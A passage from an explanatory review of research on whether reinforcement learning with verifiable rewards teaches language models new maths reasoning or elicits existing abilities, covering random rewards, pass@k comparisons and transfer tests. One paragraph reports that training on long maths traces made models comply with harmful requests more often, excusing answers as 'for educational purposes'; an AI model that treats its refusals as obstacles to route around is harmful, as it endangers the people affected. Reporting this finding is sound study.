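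The gains also appeared outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps of random-reward training without clipping, before the training became unstable and the score collapsed. It also improved with clipping. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Alibaba, improved on old AIME problems. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated too, did not improve in the same way. These results show that the effect isn't limited to one model, but they are weaker evidence against recall, because Chen and colleagues say that the distilled Llama model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH500.

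Their own explanation is that strong models lose less from random rewards. Suppose n of G attempts at a problem are right. True rewards favour the right attempts by a certain amount, and random rewards are expected to fall short of it by

n(G − n) / G.

With 8 right attempts out of 16 the loss is 4, and with 14 it is 1.75. This helps explain why training is steadier in strong models, but not why they improve. True rewards favour the right attempts by the same amount as the loss, n(G − n)/G, so random rewards favour them by zero on average. The loss is also the same for a model with 2 right attempts as for one with 14.

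Oertell, Zhan and colleagues attribute more of the effect to the algorithm. With two other reinforcement-learning methods, random rewards left performance flat, as expected. With GRPO and the related PPO, performance could drift far up or down. In a simple choice problem with no language model, GRPO also drifted towards options that were already likely, while the older REINFORCE method did not. This supports the idea that GRPO has a bias of its own, but any single successful run is less impressive because performance can drift either way.

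### The same rewards with different starting models

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the model separately from the effect of the attempts it learns from. They used two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B. One came from the end of the main pretraining stage, after 3.9 trillion tokens. The other had seen 5 billion more tokens from mid-training, the next stage, which uses selected and more task-focused text. Each version wrote a set of attempts at maths problems, which the team rewarded at random. They then trained both versions on both sets, 16 times each, and tested them on newly generated school maths problems.

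| Attempts written by | Version trained | Score before (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained version | Pretrained | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Pretrained version | Mid-trained | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-trained version | Pretrained | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-trained version | Mid-trained | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The mid-trained version gained more from the same attempts and rewards, so the quality of the attempts can't be the whole explanation. A program had just generated the test problems, so the model can't have memorised their answers. But mid-training may have included many similar problems, which would make the general pattern familiar.

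The averages are more informative than the best scores. Only a few runs came near 80%, and a researcher needs the correct answers to pick out the best run, so that choice adds information about which answers are right that the random reward doesn't contain. The outcome of a few runs also depends heavily on luck, which helps to reconcile this result with the earlier finding that OLMo models gain nothing from random rewards.

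Random-reward training can raise scores even when the questions are meaningless. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer after four hash signs. After this training, a slightly later OLMo version's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The model evidently didn't need to practise mathematics to improve. Because the instruction covered both the reasoning and the format, the experiment doesn't show which of the two the training strengthened.

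The team argues that neither clipping nor contamination fully explains the effect, and that random rewards can bring out abilities a model has but rarely uses. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a compatible result across several models and kinds of task. Surprising successes with poor rewards occurred only where the model could already find the right answer before this training, given enough attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning with true rewards also worked on harder tasks.

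The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) still calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Researchers largely agree that Qwen's random-reward gain came from something already in the model. They disagree about how much of it was recall, and the published tests don't show how much of the 21.4-point gain came from each of memorised answers, more frequent use of code and a better response to the prompt.

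## Reinforcement learning compared with many samples from the base model

Correct rewards, unlike random ones, carry information about mathematics, so RLVR with correct rewards might teach a model to solve problems that its base model could not. Researchers test this by letting the base model attempt each problem hundreds of times. If it eventually solves every problem the trained model solves, the training may only have made rare successes common.

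### How pass@k works

These comparisons use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, averaged over attempts. Pass@k at large k roughly shows which problems a model can solve at all, since at k = 256 a problem counts as solved even if only one of the 256 answers is correct.

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each in 1% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of solving a given problem at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. After RLVR, the model solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves the other.

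| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model, pass@k (%) | Trained model, pass@k (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 69 | 50 | 50 |
| 256 | 92 | 50 |

The trained model is far better for almost any practical purpose. But beyond 69 attempts, the base model solves more of the test, because the trained model finds one solution reliably and no longer finds the other.

In a real experiment nobody knows the success probabilities. Drawing exactly k answers and checking whether any is right gives a noisy estimate, so researchers draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate

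pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 answers are correct and k is 3, then 56 of the 120 possible choices contain no correct answer, and pass@3 is about 53%. Researchers then average the result over all problems. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains, the estimator assumes that the answers are independent draws from the model and that n is reasonably large relative to k.

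### Where the curves crossed

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with RLVR versions that other groups had released. They also tested two models for programming and one for maths problems with images, though these had already been fine-tuned before RLVR. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and usually gave between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem.

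The trained models were ahead at small k, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the set of university-level science problems, the base model with 32 billion weights led its RLVR version by about nine points at 128 attempts. DAPO, the RLVR model that trailed a distilled student on AIME, started nearly 30 points ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 but also fell behind as k rose.

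The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B itself on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 new ones from the same collection and on MATH500.

| Training steps | New problems, pass@1 (%) | New problems, pass@256 (%) | MATH500, pass@1 (%) | MATH500, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
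| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Accuracy nearly tripled on the new problems, while the number that the model could solve in 256 attempts fell by about 43. Coverage fell even on the problems it had practised, from 67.2% to 64.3%. The MATH500 results are less clear. After 150 training steps, the trained model was still one point ahead of the base model at 256 attempts. All six reinforcement-learning algorithms tested finished between 0.2 and 1.2 points above the base model at that number of attempts. That is a difference of at most six problems out of 500, which is close to a tie, but the curves had not clearly crossed. The crossing point evidently depends on the test and the length of training.

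Each curve is also least precise at its largest k. Yue and colleagues set n equal to that k, so the estimate there depends only on whether any answer to a question was right. On AIME, a single correct answer in a thousand attempts at a question therefore raises the curve by a whole question.

Results on individual problems support the overall pattern. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 problems and its RLVR version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

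A trained model's answers vary less, which could by itself explain why extra attempts help it less. The team therefore raised the randomness of the trained model's sampling until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. The trained model did slightly better but still fell behind the base model at large k.

They also measured how well the base model could predict the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems. On average, it predicted them about as well as its own most typical solutions. This fits the view that training reinforced existing solutions. But, as with the token counts for Llama 2, an average can hide the few unlikely tokens that determined the method.

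### Checking the working by hand

A model can reach a right answer through bad working, so Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those it got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one solution with correct working for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the RLVR model did for 23 of 25.

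The AIME 2024 analysis left out 12 of the 30 problems because the base model could occasionally answer them correctly without any working. Among the rest, the base model had solved seven very hard problems. One was excluded because its solution skipped steps, and the base model had correct working for five of the other six. The RLVR model had correct working for four out of six. These checks show that the base model's rare successes were often real solutions. However, the AIME numbers are very small, and much of the argument about large k concerns AIME.

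### Why distillation gave a different result

In the same study, Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an RLVR version and a version distilled from DeepSeek's R1. The distilled model's curve was well above the base model's at every k tested. They conclude that distillation can introduce new reasoning patterns, while RLVR remains bounded by the base model.

Such a difference is plausible because RLVR can only reinforce solutions that the model happens to write, whereas a teacher's traces can contain steps the student would hardly ever try. R1 and this student also have different base models, so it's harder to explain the result as a teacher drawing out abilities the two models already shared. But the comparison used finished public models, and the student's training set was much larger than the RLVR model's set of problems. The student's higher curve shows that it could solve more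 problems within the same number of attempts, but not whether it gained methods, facts or just the habit of working for longer.

Some summaries of *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* are less cautious than the team that wrote it. In the Q&A on the project page, the team says it did not claim that reinforcement learning cannot go beyond the base model, and that larger models and more training data might change the result.

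### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Guessing uniformly at random would produce the right answer at least once in 128 tries about 12% of the time (1 − 0.999¹²⁸), and in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. A model doesn't guess uniformly, but a thousand flawed solutions that end in plausible numbers will quite often include the right answer.

AceReason-Nemotron, a model trained with reinforcement learning, solved four AIME 2024 problems that its starting model missed in 64 attempts. Given more attempts, the starting model got three of them right within 1,024 and the fourth after 5,120. Random guessing would succeed more than 99% of the time in 5,120 tries, so correct answers alone don't prove that the starting model could solve the problems. The evidence that it could is the published examples of correct working for all four.

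Yue and colleagues reply that the curves also crossed in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests and guessing almost never works. This is a good answer to the claim that guessing explains everything, but it doesn't show how much guessing contributes on AIME.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It uses the same estimator, but c is the number of correct answers that also have correct working. The researchers applied it to DAPO and its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. A smaller model distilled from R1 judged each solution's working three times, and they calculated results for solutions that passed at least one check, a majority, or all three.

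By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with DAPO, as before. By the stricter measure, DAPO stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k. The gap was especially wide on AIME 2025, which is newer than the base model. In one lucky solution to a problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola, the base model assumed that the rhombus was a square, misplaced the point where the diagonals meet, and still got the right answer, 480.

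Training made much less difference on MATH500 and an easier school competition, because the base model soon produced correct solutions anyway. It made no difference on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to DAPO being trained on maths problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva includes many physics problems and answers in other forms.

The AIME result is the best evidence against the claim that RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent, but it relies heavily on the judge. The judge, an eight-billion-parameter model, is smaller than the models it assessed, though the team confirmed some of its verdicts by hand. It was also instructed to count missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, so it could fail a base model that reasons correctly but writes tersely and pass a trained model that spells everything out. Part of the gap might therefore be a difference in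 presentation. Yue and colleagues had the same difficulty with the AIME solution they set aside.

Wen and colleagues also give a proof that RLVR should favour correct working even though the reward depends only on the answer. The proof assumes that correct working leads to a right answer more often than flawed working does. Suppose 30% of attempts have correct working, and 90% of these reach a right answer, compared with 20% of the others. The average reward is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. On average, attempts with correct working score 0.49 above this and flawed ones 0.21 below, so training makes correct working more common.

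The argument explains how a crude reward can improve reasoning, but not how a model would find a solution it never writes. Flawed working also earns a reward if it reaches the right answer by luck. When the team repeated the DAPO training, the model eventually answered most of the easier practice questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial share of those answers still had flawed working.

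### Rare successes and reliable ones

An ability that appears once in a thousand attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt was right. In another paper called *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) propose measuring reliability directly with Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In the two-problem example, the base model's Cover@0.2 is zero and the trained model's is 50%.

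Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts, with weights k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. At k = 256, the weighted average of τ is about 0.004, so pass@k mostly measures how many problems a model solves at least a few times in a thousand attempts. On one set of probability questions, whose answers took only 30 different values, the base model solved every question at least once in 8,192 attempts. Guessing uniformly among 30 values would have a 99% chance of finding the answer to a given question within about 136 attempts.

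On maths problems of five kinds that differed from the training problems, the base model solved 14.9% in at least a fifth of its attempts and 1.1% in at least four fifths. After RLVR with GRPO, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. This gain in reliability is large and matters to users, but eliciting abilities the base model already had would also produce it. Dragoi and colleagues' measure is therefore a better measure of usefulness than pass@k at large k, but it doesn't show where the ability came from.

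### New solutions behind a falling average

A drop in pass@256 is a net change, so the model may still have gained some abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard RLVR is bound to lose some existing ones. RLVR usually samples eight attempts at a problem. If the base model solves that problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of cases, and the rare solution gets no reinforcement. If at least one attempt succeeds, pass@256 for that problem is probably close to 100% already, so further practice can make the solution more reliable but can hardly raise pass@256. That practice also makes the model's answers more uniform.

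Their training runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B fit this account. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average accuracy on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided most of that loss. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise predicts that the losses occur mainly on problems the base model rarely solves, since training can settle on a wrong approach before sampling a right one.

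Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some were solved early in training, but a larger number of other problems were no longer solved. Chance would produce changes in both directions even without training, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256.

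In a second, more informative experiment, the team trained only on problems for which all eight attempts had failed, so training could only make those failed attempts less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. When the team trained on problems with higher success rates, pass@256 fell, and it fell further as the success rate increased. The loss of coverage therefore seems to come largely from the problems used in standard RLVR rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

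### Chains of familiar steps

Training can also make a model reliable enough at single steps to complete chains that it almost never completed before, as the five-step calculation from Wang and colleagues in the first section illustrates. They tested this idea in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* with four artificial systems of rules. One is a simplified cipher machine with a three-letter state. To combine two states, the model numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds them position by position and wraps around after Z, so A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The other systems use a coded number line, knitting instructions that can cancel each other out, and turns of a Rubik's cube.

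The team trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on 12,800 problems, each with a single operation, and tested them on 800 problems that chained two to five operations. Before training, the models failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After 100 training steps, they solved 22.6% of these problems in at least 12.5% of attempts, with an average success rate of about 60% within that group. A trained model's accuracy on a whole chain closely followed the product of its accuracies on the separate operations, as the calculation predicts.

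The models can't have memorised the answers, because the tasks were generated from unusual rules. Failing 128 times in a row also makes a true success rate above about 2.3% unlikely, so the jump is too large to be an accident of sampling. A rate of 1% is still plausible, though, and the base models might have solved many of the problems in a few thousand attempts. Formatting may also have contributed to the jump, since the marking program accepted only exact matches in an artificial notation and the models' rewards started close to zero even on single operations.

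If improvement on individual steps accounts for the gain, the result does not fully support either side of the dispute. The models already had a method for combining steps, and it began to work once they became reliable enough at each one. They did not learn a new way to combine steps, because they never practised combining any. The training also made Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some single operations they had previously done well.

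### Moving the limit with a curriculum

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to address this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models a little help with such problems.

Their procedure has three rounds. In each, they sample up to 256 answers per training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs for its first success. A teacher model then writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems that the model solves very rarely or never, and they fine-tune the model on those solutions. They then train the model with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems, chosen so that it can sometimes solve enough of them. The next round starts with new samples, so the teacher's solutions cover harder problems as the model improves.

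The paper tests this on five models with seven or eight billion weights, using AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models with the curriculum and fell by 0.5 with ordinary RLVR. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500, it rose from 73.6% to 88.0% with the curriculum and fell to 55.4% with ordinary RLVR. The paper also reports that 226 of 538 previously unsolved problems across the five models became solvable, although its counts for the Qwen models don't match its percentages.

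Because it uses the teacher's solutions, this method mixes distillation with reinforcement learning. Each model received between 60 and 103 of these solutions over the three rounds, and ten worked solutions had been enough to greatly change the scores of Qwen2.5-Math. Cai and colleagues did not test a model that received the same solutions without the reinforcement learning, so their results don't show which part moved the limit.

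The baselines for the curriculum results also look weak. Ordinary RLVR raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 only from 17.7% to 24.0%, whereas Yue and colleagues, using different training problems, raised the same model's score from 34.5% to 74.4%. The model that Wen and colleagues used as a judge scored 0% on AIME 2024 in a single attempt. Because that model was trained on R1's traces, the score suggests a problem with the set-up, such as a length limit that cut its answers short, more than an inability to do the mathematics. The curriculum results are reasonable evidence that a training process can extend the set of problems a small model solves in 256 attempts, but weak evidence that reinforcement learning does so by itself.

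### What the proofs of 2026 add

All of these experiments used fairly small models and problems with known answers. Much larger systems have since solved previously unsolved problems. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. The same month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published a proof, originally found by an internal Anthropic model, that refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. Recalling a known proof or guessing a final answer can't explain these results, and they show that AI systems can reason far beyond what mathematicians had already worked out. They don't show which stage of training produced the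 ability. A finished system has been through pretraining, several kinds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it may also make many attempts at a problem and keep the one that passes a check. To separate these contributions, researchers would need to run the base models behind the proofs, which neither company has released, on the same problems with the same tools and number of attempts.

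## Maths-trained models on other subjects and altered problems

Most of the experiments so far trained a model on mathematics and then tested it on more mathematics. If training improved how a model works through problems, the model should also do better on problems that look quite different from the ones it practised on. Memorised answers would not help with those problems, and a copied style should help only where the style itself is useful. Researchers have therefore tested maths-trained models on other subjects and on altered versions of familiar problems. They have also checked whether the models do more work on harder problems.

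### From maths to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model with 14 billion weights, on only maths problems, about 47,000 of them. They trained one copy by supervised fine-tuning on a larger Qwen3 model's traces, all of which ended in the right answer, and another by reinforcement learning with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent on eight of the twelve tests.

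| Test | Task | Base model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Medical exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA | Conversation about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
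| HaluEval | Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two copies improved about equally on MATH500. The reinforcement-learning copy also improved on every other test in the table, while the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) copy got worse on five of them.

To compare many models at once, the team defined a transferability index. For each group of tests, they averaged the relative gains,

ΔR = average of (trained score − base score) / base score,

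and then divided the result for the new subjects by the result for mathematics:

TI = 100 · ΔR(other) / ΔR(maths).

If a model's maths scores rise by 50% on average and its scores in other subjects rise by 10%, the index is 20. A negative index means that the other scores fell.

The index can give odd values when a base score or the maths gain is small. Another SFT copy, trained on shorter answers without long traces, got an index of 741.5 on the non-mathematical reasoning tests, although it got worse at programming and medicine. Nearly all of that figure comes from ACPBench, where the copy's score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. ACPBench is multiple choice, so a base score of 10.7% is probably worse than guessing, and much of the gain may come just from giving readable answers. For the two copies in the table, the published scores give an index of about 84 with reinforcement learning and 86 with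 SFT (the paper lists 79.6 and 68.6). Without ACPBench, the average relative gain is 26% with reinforcement learning and about zero with SFT. The separate scores therefore support the team's conclusion better than the index does.

The extreme losses need the same caution. HaluEval questions take a yes or no answer, so random guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% therefore reflects a failure to answer in the expected form more than a lost ability to spot invented facts.

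Huan and colleagues also calculated the index for public models that other groups had trained. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually scored higher than supervised ones. However, DAPO, the RLVR model from earlier sections, scored 15.8 on other reasoning and −6.8 on tests that need little reasoning, while LIMO-32B, a supervised model, scored slightly higher on both, at 16.8 and −6.7.

### What moved inside the models

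To explain the difference, Huan and colleagues compared each trained copy's activations with the base model's on the same questions. They reduced the activations in each layer to two directions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. They then averaged the positions over all layers and measured how far the average had moved from the base model's.

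On maths questions, the SFT copy's activations moved by 19.2 units and the reinforcement-learning copy's by 8.5. On the tests that need little reasoning, where the SFT copy lost most, the two copies' activations moved almost equally far (38.2 and 36.9). Those of the copy trained on shorter answers moved three times as far on the same tests (113.7), yet that copy lost less. So the distance a model's activations have moved doesn't seem to explain what it forgot.

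The team repeated the token comparison that Lin and colleagues had made for Llama 2, checking how the base model ranked each token the trained model wrote. The average drop in rank was 0.98 places for the reinforcement-learning copy and 10.6 for the copy trained on shorter answers. When the request was for a resignation email to a boss, 14 tokens had changed rank in the reinforcement-learning copy's response, compared with 158 in an SFT copy's, including "Hmm", "Alternatively" and a string of "Wait"s. Longer responses give more tokens a chance to shift, but this looks like a habit from maths traces appearing in a task that doesn't need it.

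The first version of the paper credited reinforcement learning with the better transfer. The ICML 2026 revision, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, instead identifies training on the model's own text (on-policy training) as the key factor, whether the signal comes from a reward or from supervised learning. This agrees with on-policy distillation experiments by Li and colleagues, in which maths training also improved programming. A plausible reason is that a model's own attempts consist of tokens to which it already assigns high probability, whereas a teacher's traces push it towards thousands of unfamiliar choices of wording, most of them unrelated to the mathematics.

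But much of this is about forgetting. The reinforcement-learning copy scored 70.0% on IFEval, compared with 69.2% before training, which shows that it kept an old ability, not that it gained a new one. The SFT copy could have learned a useful procedure while losing the habit of answering briefly. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained one model on the same maths problems in both ways. Reinforcement learning improved its maths slightly, while SFT improved it more but did more damage elsewhere. They suspected that SFT was overwriting stored knowledge, but when they tested this by freezing parts of the network, the results were inconclusive.

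The rise in the programming score from 29.7% to 40.6% is better evidence that something useful carried over from mathematics, because remembering the answers to maths problems can't explain it. The rise could still come from a general habit, such as writing out the steps or finishing with a clear answer, which would raise scores in any subject.

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, tested five skills separately: calculating, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and finding errors. Models trained with reinforcement learning had more even profiles, while SFT models often did well at one or two skills, frequently including finding errors, and fell below the base model at others, such as simulation. But the error-finding test requires an explicit self-check as well as a right answer, so a model that has learned to write "wait, let's recheck" may have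 an advantage. The study also used the training recipe from Huan and colleagues and shares an author with theirs, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

### Transfer that arrives late

By 2026 many researchers had accepted a slogan from a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, that SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that some of the evidence for this came from stopping training too early. They trained the same Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with long traces from the same teacher. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at maths, little better at science or programming, and worse at following instructions, much as Huan and colleagues had found.

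They then continued training for eight passes. On several tests outside mathematics, scores fell, recovered, and then rose above the base model's. Huan and colleagues had stopped their SFT after one and a half passes, or roughly 140 updates, while this run had 640.

Response length also rose and fell. Early in training, the model wrote very long responses that kept exploring unproductive paths. Later it wrote less and was right more often, and its correct responses contained more checks. A program counted the checks by looking for set phrases, so the count is rough. The model seems to have learned what a long trace looks like before it learned to use one. Someone who tested it only at the low point would have correctly concluded that that version of the model had copied a style.

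Ren and colleagues also varied the training data. One set kept the same maths problems and final solutions but removed the long traces that came before the solutions. Another replaced mathematics with traces from the number game Countdown. The table shows the percentage scores after eight passes.

| Test | Base model | Maths with traces | Maths without traces | Countdown with traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
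| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 66.0 | 17.0 | 41.7 |
| MATH500 | 77.8 | 95.1 | 82.4 | 91.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 55.1 | 40.3 | 43.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.1 | 63.3 | 48.3 | 53.0 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 61.3 |

The Countdown result is the most informative one here. A model can't learn geometry or physics from a game of sums, yet its score nearly tripled on AIME and rose by nine points on graduate-level science. It could learn to try an approach, detect that the approach had failed and try another. That is a change in how the model reaches answers, and recall can't explain it. However, the training may well have elicited an ability the model already had. The same training barely helped InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker base model, whose MATH500 score rose from 53.7% to 54.5%. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough mathematical knowledge before a general search procedure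 can help.

Repeating the examples also helped. With the number and size of the updates fixed, the model scored 59.9% on the science test after eight passes through 2,500 examples, and 46.8% after one pass through 20,000. If repetition only made the model memorise the maths solutions, it would not help with chemistry.

When four Qwen3 models were trained on identical traces, the larger ones improved more. The smallest, with 1.7 billion weights, gained little or got worse even in mathematics, and its responses stayed long. Examples that teach one model a procedure can therefore teach another little more than a way of writing.

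In a comparison with GRPO on the same problems and the same number of updates, SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. This shows that the slogan isn't a general law, but it doesn't establish the reverse, because the two methods used different amounts of computing and GRPO is sensitive to its settings. The result is also consistent with the revised paper by Huan and colleagues, because on-policy training may avoid the early losses that off-policy training takes hundreds of updates to repair.

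After training on long maths traces, the models also complied with harmful requests more often. Phrases that excuse a harmful answer, such as "for educational purposes", appeared in 67.3% of responses, compared with 31.0% after training without the traces and 6.3% for the base model. The team guesses that the model had learned to keep looking for ways round obstacles and treated its own refusal as one of them.

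### Changing the numbers

Altering a familiar problem tests more directly for memorised answers. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) turns competition problems into templates. One problem asks for the area of the region ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1, which is 8. The template replaces each 1 with the variable *a*, and the area becomes 8*a*². A model that has only memorised the 8 will fail when *a* is 3 and the answer is 72.

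They tested up to five versions of each problem and calculated two scores. The loose score is average accuracy over the versions, and the strict score counts a problem only if the model gets every version right. The table gives results in per cent for AMC 2023, an American school competition.

| Model | Original problems | Altered, loose | Altered, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 |
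| Oat-Zero-7B (after RLVR) | 65.6 | 54.4 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 33.4 | 27.4 | 3.1 |
| DAPO (after RLVR) | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.8 |

Yao and colleagues recommend the strict score, and conclude from the steep drops that some reinforcement-learning methods rely on superficial heuristics. But a strict score would fall even if the model had memorised nothing. If a model has an independent 86% chance of getting each of five versions right, it will get all five right only 47% of the time.

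More importantly, the base models' scores also dropped. DAPO was 58.9 points ahead of its base model on the original problems, and 58.3 points ahead by the loose score and 66.7 by the strict score on the altered ones. Oat-Zero's lead grew from 28.7 points to 31.7 and 34.8. Contamination probably accounts for part of the drop in Qwen's case, but the gain from training remained almost completely intact when the numbers changed. One would expect the opposite if RLVR had mainly taught the models to recall answers. Either elicitation or new inference would produce this result.

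*LUMOS* (2026) compares models' scores on problems that were in the training data with their scores on problems that were not. A supervised model with seven billion weights did slightly better on the familiar problems (20.1%) than on three unfamiliar sets (15.7–18.3%). An RLVR model of the same size scored higher on an unfamiliar set (74.3%) than on the familiar problems (66.6%), which *LUMOS* takes as a sign that it had learned procedures. But the sets may differ in difficulty, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison between the same problems and altered versions of them.

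### Changing the wording or the rules

Researchers can also change a problem's wording without changing the mathematics. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 school maths problems in pairs. In about half of the pairs, the second version renames the characters, and in the rest it writes the numbers differently, such as "60 percent" for "60%". The paper counts a flip when a model answers the original correctly and the reworded version incorrectly. Flips in the other direction also matter, because a model that is simply unreliable will produce both kinds, while a model that depends on familiar wording should mostly produce the first.

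Counterfactual problems change a rule. For example, 12 is 2² × 3, so it has (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 6 divisors. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, told a model to add the brackets instead of multiplying them, which gives 5. The model found the right factors but used the usual rule and answered 6. On a set of such problems, a seven-billion-weight Qwen model scored 41.2% after reinforcement learning, compared with 74.8% on ordinary problems. A smaller one scored 36.0% and 64.2%.

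Chen and colleagues conclude that the models recite instead of reasoning. Accuracy alone can't establish this, because a model may also get confused by a strange rule, such as their definition of speed as time divided by distance, or take it for a misprint. *MatheMagic* (2025) counts how often a model's wrong answer would have been right under ordinary arithmetic, which separates falling back on the old rule from other mistakes. Less capable models kept applying the old rule even after many examples of the new one.

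Neither result shows what reinforcement learning did. Chen and colleagues did not test the models on the counterfactual problems before this training. If the larger model would have scored 35% then, training made it better at following new rules, but if it would have scored 50%, training made it more rigid. The drop from 74.8% to 41.2% is consistent with either possibility. The models had also started from a high level, and reinforcement learning raised the larger one's score on an ordinary maths test only from 68.8% to 74.0%. Most of its performance on both kinds of problem therefore probably came from earlier training.

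Two other experiments in the paper include the missing comparison. In the first, the team trained models on 2,000 similar problems and tested them on five groups of 80 problems, each less like the training set than the last. They measured similarity with a program that converts a text's meaning into numbers. The larger model gained 7.25 points over its starting point on the closest group, and this gain shrank steadily to a loss of 2.5 points on the farthest. The smaller model went from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. A loss of 2.5 points is only two problems out of 80, so the shrinking gain is better established than the final loss. A narrow gain can still reflect a change in reasoning, just as a student who has learned to solve quartic equations by substitution has a new method even though it won't help with geometry.

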